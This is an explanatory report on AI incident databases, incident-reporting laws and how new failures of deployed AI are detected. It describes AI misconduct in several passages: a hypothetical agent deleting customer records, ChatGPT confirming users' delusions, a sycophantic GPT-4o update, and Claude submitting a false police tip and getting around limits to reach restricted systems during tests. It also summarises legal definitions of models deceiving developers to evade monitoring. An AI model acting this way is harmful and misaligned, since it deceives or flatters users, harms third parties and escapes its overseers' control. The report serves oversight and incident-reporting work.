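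This objection is correct about discovering a fault, but it doesn't apply to recording one. In the guide's pneumonia example, a report about one patient prompts an investigation that compares many patients, and a code then records the biased training data. Individual reports can also reveal some faults without any comparison between patients. MAUDE has only two reports about one remote patient monitoring system, but both describe a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which a regulator should take seriously even without evidence from many patients.

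## Which categories do AI incident databases and reporting laws use?

The FDA has collected reports of medical device failures for decades, but no agency has done the same for most AI systems, which aren't medical devices. Public databases are meant to fill this gap and rely mainly on news articles. Several new laws also require developers to report the worst events to a government. The databases and laws both cover AI incidents, events where an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Some also cover near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't.

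Each database and law has its own categories. Three invented reports make them easier to compare:

- Over four months, a chatbot agrees with a user named Martin that his neighbors are sending him coded messages. He breaks off contact with his family and hardly leaves his apartment, but nobody suffers a physical injury.
- A bank's lending model treats all ethnic groups alike when the bank introduces it. Then the economy changes, and within two years the model is turning down many creditworthy applicants from one group.
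- A company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to free up storage space. The agent deletes a customer's order records, which have no backup.

Suppose the chatbot and the agent run on one of the largest general-purpose models, and the lending model is a small program the bank trained on its own data.

### Most incidents come from the news

The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named contributors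 had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The top sources were American and British news outlets, led by The Guardian.

The AIAAIC Repository (for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") also accepts public submissions and has a broader scope. For example, it lists smog from the gas turbines of an xAI data center. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) argues that this is not an AI incident. The repository's definition of an incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), is narrower in another respect because it requires a "sudden" event. Martin's delusion and the bank's discrimination both developed gradually, so they might fit better among the repository's "issues", a separate type of entry.

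Combining the two databases would be difficult. As of 2024, they had only six fields in common, and neither had a standard field for an incident's cause or severity. AIAAIC did code harms, but only its premium members could see those codes.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software instead of volunteers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service groups articles about the same event and tags those that mention AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each tagged event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it could plausibly occur. GPT-4o also codes each article separately, and the event gets the most common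 code. Another model uses the top three articles to add the type of harm, the severity and the people affected.

The software analyzes about 1,000 events a day. The OECD says in one place that this yields about 10 incidents and hazards a day and in another that it yields 30. Either way, the software discards at least 97% of events. If 1% of the discarded events were actually incidents or hazards, it would miss about 10 a day, possibly as many as it keeps.

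The process starts with articles tagged as being about AI, so it misses some incidents. If a newspaper reports that a bank is turning down applicants from one ethnic group, and the reporter doesn't know that a model makes the decisions, the software will never process the article. The OECD is developing a form for direct submissions, which could help people report incidents they know more about than the press does.

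Databases built from news also reflect what the news tends to cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that they contain too many acute, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic, diffuse ones. The deleted records would make a good news story on the day of the deletion, but the lending model probably would not, because it involved no single event to report.

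### Some schemes classify causes and others classify harms

A database can classify an incident by what went wrong or by who was harmed. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme classifies by what went wrong. It records the system's purpose (such as recognizing faces), the technology it used, and the technical fault that caused the failure. Concept drift is one of the possible faults, so the lending model fits a specific category. Because news articles seldom explain technical faults, GMF lets coders mark a cause as "known" or "potential".

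The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project, has a much simpler causal scheme. It records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. All three invented reports would probably get the same codes (AI, unintentional, after deployment), so counting incidents by these codes would not distinguish a report of a delusion from a report of a deleted file.

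The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University classifies harms instead. Its scheme separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that might occur. Krawczyk and colleagues explain that an event counts as an AI harm only if someone experienced the harm, there was a harmful event or issue, an AI system was involved, and the harm was directly linked to the system's behavior. That link would be hard to establish for Martin, because he might have become delusional even without the chatbot.

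MIT also has a harm-oriented scheme, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The lending model belongs under "Discrimination & Toxicity". Martin's case fits best in the domain for human-computer interaction, which includes people relying too much on AI. That placement is reasonable, but the same domain would also cover people who trusted a chatbot's bad travel directions.

Several schemes are useful, as Sidhu and colleagues argue, because they answer different questions. A developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know the causes, while a health agency needs to know which harms occurred. But the schemes help only if people apply them. In the AI Incident Database, these codes are optional, most reports have none, and nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole database on the site itself.

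Schemes based on causes also go out of date faster. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on technologies from before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the scheme often would make it hard to compare one year with another, as with the CFPB's menus. Headings for harms last longer because people can lose money or be hurt in much the same ways whatever the technology. But people are also more likely to file a new kind of failure under one of these headings without anyone noticing, as happened with "Deposits and withdrawals" in Dana's case.

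### Language models now assign many of the codes

The MIT project's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to code all the reports in the AI Incident Database. To test how reliable this is, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by a form of kappa, was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act, scores conventionally labeled "fair" and "moderate".

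Several models did at least as well as the experts on severity and on MIT's causal scheme and seven domains. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on every scheme.

The improvement may not carry over to other incidents, because the researchers wrote and tested the clarifications on the same ten. They plan to check it on a separate set. They also measured the experts against each other but the models against a consensus the experts reached after discussion. A consensus has fewer mistakes than either expert's own ratings, so a model can agree with it more often than the experts agreed with each other without being a better judge than they are. The models also had to choose a single category in each scheme. MIT is considering a score for every category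 instead, which would let Martin's report count partly as a problem of human-computer interaction and partly as a system failure.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organizations respond to incidents, reports higher agreement. Two people had an average kappa of 0.76, and a language model had kappas of 0.84 and 0.88 when compared with them. Agreement varied widely by category, however, and the two people's kappa was only 0.17 for protections against conflicts of interest.

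High agreement also doesn't show how many incidents the list fails to cover. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to match 286 incidents to a list of 171 work tasks. Two researchers checked a sample, and kappa reached 0.97 after some changes to the instructions. The study then dropped every incident that matched no task on the list. It reports dropping 66, but its totals of 286 before and 214 after imply 72, or a quarter of the incidents. Dropping them made sense because each task had to be linked to a survey. But if people had begun to use AI for a kind of work that wasn't on the list, the study would have dropped those incidents too.

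An incident that fits none of a scheme's categories can still count as correctly classified. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security weaknesses, with "out of scope" for anything else. It gives a biased hiring tool as an example of a real harm for which "out of scope" is the correct classification, and this is right for a list of weaknesses in language models. The drifting lending model would also be out of scope, so a reader who took the 20 totals as a picture of AI harm would miss both cases.

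### What the law requires companies to report

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report any "serious incident" to national authorities. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect, but it must have occurred, so near misses don't count.

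FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that most of the Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, and that the amendment of July 2026 left that date unchanged. Article 73 has no separate date, so the duty to report formally applies from then too. But the amendment postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. The duty to report therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

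Even then, it will leave out most incidents in the databases. In an earlier analysis on the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 35% of incidents fell in the Act's high-risk level and another 3% in its prohibited level. If that is roughly right, about six in ten incidents involve systems for which Article 73 requires no report, however serious the harm.

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The chapter containing this duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office act on complaints about the systems it supervises, so a case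 can start without a report from the company.

Three US states have much narrower laws. They apply to developers of frontier models, which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of California's law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) without authorization, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
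2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

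Only the rule on deception covers near misses, since it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. If thieves steal a model's weights and no death, injury or catastrophe has yet resulted, the developer has no duty under this law to report the theft. California's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, reproduced by FindLaw, that includes theft of weights leading to property damage.

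The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four kinds but have shorter deadlines.

| Law | Deadline | Start | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice | No |
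| California SB 53 | 15 days | January 2026 | Only deception by a model |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 | Only deception by a model |
| Illinois | 72 hours | January 2027 | Only deception by a model |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Members of the public can file reports in these states too, but the form must include a field for the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Martin's sister would have to choose among four kinds of event, with no "Other" option, and none of the four resembles what happened to him. Officials must review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public. The laws also exempt developers' reports from public records requests. Outsiders will get only anonymized, aggregated information once a year,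 so nobody outside government could do what the Wisconsin trooper did with complaints about the Cobalt.

The laws do provide for some revision. New York and Illinois require their agencies to include any recommended changes to the law in these yearly reports. California requires a yearly review of three definitions covering frontier models and their developers, but not of the definition of a critical safety incident.

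### Where the three reports end up

The table shows the most likely result for each report. The databases would record these events only if somebody submitted or published a story about them.

| Scheme or law | Chatbot and delusion | Drifting lending model | Agent that deletes records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm | Alleged harm | Alleged harm |
| AIAAIC | Issue | Issue | Incident |
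| OECD monitor | Harm to health, if the delusion qualifies | Violation of rights | Harm to property |
| CSET (harms) | Intangible harm | Violation of rights or financial loss | Financial loss |
| MIT domains (harms) | Human-computer interaction | Discrimination | System failure |
| GMF (causes) | Unclear | Concept drift | Unclear |
| MIT causal scheme | AI, unintentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
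| EU Article 73 | No report required | Report within 15 days, from December 2027 | No report required |
| EU Article 55 | Report if the harm to health is serious | No report required | Report if the harm to property is serious |
| California, New York, Illinois | No report required | No report required | No report required |

Every report fits a heading in nearly every database, though some of the headings are vague. The laws' categories are precise, but most of the events in these reports fall outside them.

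The lending model has the clearest legal category, because credit decisions affect access to essential services and EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination. But someone has to notice the discrimination before it can be reported, and each rejected applicant knows about only one decision, like the patients whom a medical device wrongly gave an 80% chance of disease. The bank or the provider would have to compare approval rates across groups and over time, and a provider that never did so would have nothing to report. The three US state laws don't apply, because the model is far too small.

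The states' laws don't cover Martin's case, even though his chatbot runs on a frontier model, because he suffered no bodily injury and nobody lost control of the model in the usual sense. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot isn't normally one. Article 55 might apply, depending on whether his delusion counts as "serious harm to a person's health". A psychiatrist might well conclude that it does, but the developer has only the conversations and might never find out that he stopped leaving his apartment.

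The deleted records could count as property under the state laws, which include intangible property, but the loss would fall far short of the $1 billion threshold. If the same agent separately deleted records for 10,000 customers, at a cost of $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, yet no single deletion would come close to the threshold. Whether these deletions count as one incident or 10,000 is an open question, as Sidhu and colleagues note about failures that recur across many deployments of the same model.

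These gaps are partly deliberate, because the state laws are about catastrophes and legislators wanted to avoid burdening companies with reports of ordinary faults. Other laws against discrimination or negligence may still apply. But people may assume "AI incident reporting" covers more than it does. Legal Examiner's *Illinois new AI law starts January 2027* points out that the Illinois reporting duty doesn't cover insurance claims denied by an algorithm or layoffs in which software allegedly singled out people who had taken medical leave.

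### More incidents don't necessarily mean more danger

If the databases recorded every report like Martin's and the number doubled in a year, chatbots might have become more harmful, more people might be using them, or journalists might have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts don't separate these explanations. They propose dividing an estimate of total harm, H, by an estimate of exposure, E, which is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, and comparing H/E between two periods. They call a trend "escalating" if H/E and E are both rising, "mitigating" if E is rising but H/E is falling, "concentrating" if E is falling but H/E is rising, and "receding" if neither is rising.

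The researchers' main example is a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, thoughts of suicide or self-harm when people in the United States turn to it for support. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found 2 matching incidents from 2024 and 12 from 2025. In the OECD monitor, it found 8 from 2024 and 77 from 2025, but only 1 and 3 individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

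Such counts can't measure something that happens in private, so the researchers made their own estimate. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots, the researchers estimated 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They put the number with a harmful response at 2.4 million and 4 million. The change in risk per conversation is then

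(4 / 12) ÷ (2.4 / 4) = 0.33 / 0.60 = 0.56

The risk in each conversation fell by 44%, which a developer could fairly call progress. But the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, and a health agency should plan for that increase.

The estimated fall in risk depends heavily on OpenAI's tests of its own models. From these tests, the researchers assumed that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that, and applied the same rates to every company's chatbots. If the companion chatbots that are popular with teenagers didn't improve as quickly, the true fall was smaller. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest separate estimates for teenagers and for companion chatbots. With rough allowances for error, they gave "mitigating" a probability of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

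The adjustment is still a clear improvement on raw counts. It works less well for deliberate harm, because criminals don't report how many people they target. Mengesha and colleagues also tried it on fraud with copied voices, as in Dana's case. To classify the trend, they had to use the general population at risk as the exposure, which they admit is a weak substitute for the number of people criminals tried to deceive.

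The method only works for harms that someone already knows about, because an analyst must begin with a precise question that names the people at risk, what exposes them, the harmful event and the period. The paper states that applying the framework "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

When the researchers' software searches a database, it also returns partial matches, incidents that fit some parts of the question but not others, and these might help a little. The researchers treat a large number of them as a sign that the question is too narrow. A search for chatbots that encouraged self-harm could return Martin's case as a partial match, since it involves the same kind of system but a different harm. An analyst who read the partial matches might notice that several described delusions.

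## How have new failures of deployed AI come to light?

Martin is invented, but real people have reported similar experiences. In March 2025, a woman in Utah told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces consumer protection law, that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication. It took about five months for complaints like hers to become public. Two other failures came to light sooner, and by different routes:

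| Failure | First known sign | Who recognized it | Closest existing category | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT encouraged delusions | Complaint in March 2025 | Reporters who requested complaints | Possibly "Other" | About 5 months |
| A ChatGPT update flattered users | Testers' unease before the release on April 24, 2025 | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | A rule against flattery, but no test for it | 3 days after release |
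| Claude sent police a false tip | The tip itself, on July 18, 2026 | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | "Spam" | 72 days |

### Complaints to the FTC about delusions

The technology news site Gizmodo filed a Freedom of Information Act request with the FTC for a year of complaints about ChatGPT. There were 93, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Some, such as those about canceling a subscription or scams on fake ChatGPT sites, would fit an ordinary category scheme. Others were about bad advice, including feeding instructions that made a puppy sick.

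Gizmodo reprints eight of the complaints, and at least four describe ChatGPT creating or confirming false beliefs. Someone in Virginia went more than 24 hours without sleep after weeks of conversations about assassination threats. A user in Washington asked ChatGPT whether they were hallucinating, and it assured them they weren't.

A woman in Utah went to the FTC because she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI. Her complaint is in the third person ("The consumer is reporting on behalf of her son"), so someone else probably typed it for her. The FTC keeps such complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with other law enforcement agencies. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that the database held about 200 complaints about major AI companies.

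It is unclear how the FTC coded the complaints about delusions. In the raw complaints published by FedScoop (2025), the words "Other-Other Update" follow at least five complaints, on subjects as different as lost data and misleading advertising. This looks like a catch-all category, though nothing in the file confirms it. One person, who described a disturbing exchange with ChatGPT after a son's funeral, began by doubting that the FTC was the right place to complain.

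The reporters found the pattern by searching for a product's name. This supports the use of fixed fields, because the name narrowed a huge database to 93 complaints, which one person could read in a day. Searching for the harm would have worked less well, because only two of the eight complaints in Gizmodo's article contain the word "delusion" or "delusional", while others refer to "trauma by simulation" or "derealization". Searching by name also returns irrelevant complaints, such as one about a fake job offer that used a web address containing "openai", but a reader can easily skip those.

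Gizmodo's article appeared soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and WIRED reported on such complaints that October. The FTC may have noticed the pattern earlier without announcing it. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency doesn't respond to individual complaints but uses them to direct investigations and inform consumers about fraud trends. She did not say whether the agency was using them to investigate any AI service.

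In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with the suicide of a 16-year-old whose conversations with ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. This death may therefore have done more than the complaints to prompt the inquiry.

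OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo and declined to comment to FedScoop. The company had recently acknowledged in a blog post that AI can feel "more responsive and personal" than earlier technologies, especially to vulnerable people, and said it was working with experts.

The complaints are weak evidence about causes. The FTC had removed identifying details, so neither outlet could verify them, and the son in Utah might have become delusional without ChatGPT. Several people reported that ChatGPT had confessed to deceiving them on purpose. These confessions are unreliable because a chatbot that agrees too readily with its users will probably agree when they accuse it of something. An investigator who took the confessions literally would look for a plan to deceive and might overlook the excessive agreement.

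### A flattering update passed OpenAI's tests

A clearer case of excessive agreement came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI calls this sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update with automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, which dealt mainly with malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff chatted with the model to get a sense of its behavior, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product.

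None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI knew about the problem. Its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore had a category for this failure, but it wasn't among the categories that determined whether a model would be released. One reason may be that people's use of ChatGPT had changed. OpenAI says it hadn't seen as many people seeking deeply personal advice a year earlier.

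Some of the staff who chatted with the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't call this sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against good test results and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the model. It released the update and now calls that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check because people tend to enjoy flattery, so a model that praises them more can score better. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse. Each of the update's main changes had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI suspects that together they made the model sycophantic.

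OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained about "absurd, unearned praise" and quoted the model as calling someone "divine and chosen". OpenAI doesn't specify how much it learned from such complaints and how much from its own usage data.

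GPT‑4o's sycophancy was easy to notice because it appeared suddenly and affected many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users. If only one in 100,000 had complained, the company would have received 5,000 complaints. Users could also compare the model with the one they had used a few days before.

The delusions began before the update. The woman in Utah complained in March, and the Washington conversation about hallucinations took place on April 11. Similar complaints followed in June and July, after OpenAI had restored the old version. The update may have made the problem worse for a few days, but it can't have been the only cause. OpenAI's monitoring caught a sudden increase in agreement, but the earlier level, which was already harming some people, attracted less attention. An agency that compares this month's complaints with its usual monthly average can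 also overlook a steady harm.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, which should catch another update like this one. It also promised to treat staff unease as a possible reason to delay a release, even when the metrics look good. The second promise is more useful for catching faults that nobody has named yet.

### A false tip in a spam folder

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of these pages had a form that the Philadelphia police use to collect tips about unsolved murders. On July 18, Claude filled in the form as someone who might have information about a real case.

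According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". A false witness statement didn't clearly fit any of these prohibitions. The specific ones covered familiar ways to cause trouble on a website, and the only general one left Claude to judge what counted as destructive.

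The notification email for the tip went to spam, and nobody at the police department read it. This triage kept detectives from wasting time on an invented witness, but it also kept the police from learning that an AI system had sent them false information. A human reader might not have realized this either. The tip was vague and the name and contact fields were blank, so an officer could reasonably have dismissed it as a useless tip from a person.

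Anthropic found the tip in its own records on September 28, 72 days after Claude had sent it, and stopped the test that day. It told the police on October 7 and published its report two days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) confirms the October 7 date. The police criticized the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had notified them as soon as its technical review was complete. Nine days seems long when Anthropic could have phoned the police, but most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

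If somebody had noticed the police tip in July, Anthropic might have restricted such tests before August. Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, 19 of them in August. All were incomplete and the department processed none, so an ordinary check again prevented further trouble.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior: exploiting a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on a web tool. Anthropic judges the real-world impact to have been minimal. It attributes most of the behavior to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This category usefully connects events that look different from outside, but it fits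 the case of the police tip form poorly. No restriction seems to have been in Claude's way, and Anthropic says that Claude appeared to be producing example content. It might be more accurate to say that Claude treated a real form as an exercise. If Anthropic's staff looked only for persistence, they could miss other cases of this.

### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic began reviewing its past test records in July, after OpenAI disclosed incidents of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It started with cybersecurity tests, where serious incidents seemed most likely, and ended with lower-risk tests such as the one with random web pages. The order was sensible, but it added to the delay in finding the tip.

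Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the first searches, in which an AI agent examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents where Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

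Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is good evidence that automated review can handle volumes that people can't, as Clio's discovery of coordinated accounts also suggested. It is weaker evidence that nothing remains to be found. If the search caught only half of such incidents, it would still have about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four. Its designers also presumably knew about these four when they built it. The police tip, which came to light 19 days after Anthropic published these results, doesn't contradict them, since Anthropic considers it much less severe. But it shows that a search for severe incidents can leave other kinds undiscovered.

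The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If a business runs an agent for its own purposes and doesn't save a record, the only trace of a failure might be a false tip in somebody's spam folder.

### People or monitors?

The best systematic evidence on which channels detect most failures comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The study examined hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's generative AI services, which host OpenAI's models among others. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

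Most of these incidents were not harms like Martin's. About half of the severe ones were slow or unreliable service, and another 36% were failures to deploy a model or other resource. Monitors should be good at detecting such problems. One, for example, raises an alarm if more than 4% of requests fail within an hour.

The remaining 14.5% of severe incidents were what the study calls "invalid inference", in which the model runs without an error but gives a bad answer, or a content filter malfunctions. Users often reported these. A monitor that counts failed requests would record a flattering answer, or one that confirms a delusion, as a success. People therefore probably report much more than 38.3% of these incidents, although the study gives no separate figure.

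Part of the gap between AI and other services may be temporary. Nearly half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Their monitors were also less varied, with 25.9 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74.4 in other services. The data end in February 2024, so Microsoft's monitors may well catch a larger share of incidents today.

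Incidents that monitors detected went to the right team on the first attempt 90.7% of the time, compared with 85.7% for those that people reported. Engineers also resolved incidents faster when monitors detected them, partly because the alerts often linked to instructions for fixing the problem. Such instructions exist only for problems that somebody has seen before, so they wouldn't help engineers in the same way with a new failure.

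False alarms made up 6.6% of reports from people and 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. A company that filtered out customers' reports as noise would therefore discard some of its better evidence.

Sidhu and colleagues report that AI companies now combine several layers of monitoring. Fast programs screen conversations as they happen, slower ones examine the conversations flagged by the first, and others periodically review stored records. But the researchers argue that a company may be unable to detect harm spread thinly over many people, and that only reports from those affected can reveal it. In Martin's case, the report would probably have to come from his sister.

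Near misses are even less likely to be discovered, because nobody has been hurt or has a reason to complain. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. The police tip was arguably a near miss, and it came to light only because the company that caused it went looking.

### Failures that nobody has found

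Microsoft's figures cover only incidents that a person or a monitor noticed. If another 50 incidents went unnoticed for every 100 recorded, monitors would have detected about 41% of all incidents instead of 62%. There is no way to tell from the records how many incidents went unnoticed.

The delays in the table at the start of this section have a similar bias. They make detection look faster than it is, because the failures that take longest to detect aren't known yet. Suppose that 100 new failures begin on the same day, and that 50 come to light after one month and the other 50 after five years. After two years, an analyst would know of only the first 50, with an average delay of one month. The average for all 100 is 30.5 months.

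Unusual circumstances also helped expose each of the three failures. Reporters could request the complaints about ChatGPT because a federal agency held them and the law gives the public access. The flattering update changed a product for hundreds of millions of people within two days. Anthropic had complete records of its tests and chose to search them and publish what it found. A gradual failure in a small company's product, with few users and no saved conversations, would have none of these advantages. The bank's lending model that slowly became biased against one ethnic group is an example.

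Regulators can't tell from complaint counts how much harm goes unreported. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide when Gizmodo counted 93 complaints in a year, or one for every 7.5 million users. Serious harm may be rare, or hardly anyone may think of writing to the FTC about a chatbot. At the 0.15% rate that OpenAI reported, about a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT may have done many of them no harm, and it may have helped some. But if one in 1,000 had been harmed and had complained to the FTC, the agency would have received about 1,000 complaints a week.

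## How can a reporting system keep new harms visible?

An agency can notice a new harm only if reports preserve what was new about it and somebody reads enough of them to see a pattern. Changes to the form, the software and the routine for reading reports can help with both. Most of these changes are cheap, but researchers have tested few of them on real complaints.

### Ask for the story before the heading

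Dana has to choose a product and an issue before she can describe the copied voice. An agency could instead let her name her bank and write her narrative first, then show her a few headings suggested by software, all of which she could reject. The Pew experiment suggests that seeing a list first can narrow what people report, though Dana might well mention the voice either way.

Sidhu and colleagues warn, however, that free-text questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless an investigation follows. They compare two forms for AI incidents. The European Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves the definitive cause to a later report, while the OECD's framework has detailed categories of cause from the start. The Commission's approach suits a new harm better, because the first person to report it seldom knows the cause.

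A form can also offer both free text and fixed lists. In January 2021, the World Health Organization and its partner in Uppsala introduced an online form for reporting side effects of vaccines. According to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025), users could write free text, search the full list of medical terms or pick from a short list of common side effects. Many busy users would probably choose the short list because it is the quickest option.

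### FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Some accepted only security vulnerabilities, and some covered only one company's products. The number of required fields ranged from 4 to about 20.

The researchers then built a system in which people can report any flaw in any AI system, whether or not it has hurt anyone. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even sending the evidence may be illegal. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

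These opening questions lose less information than a menu of topics, because "Has this caused harm?" applies even to a harm that nobody has named. But a reporter may not know the answer. When security researchers tried early versions of the form with real flaws they had found, they pointed out that some questions had no "unknown" option, and the developers revised the form.

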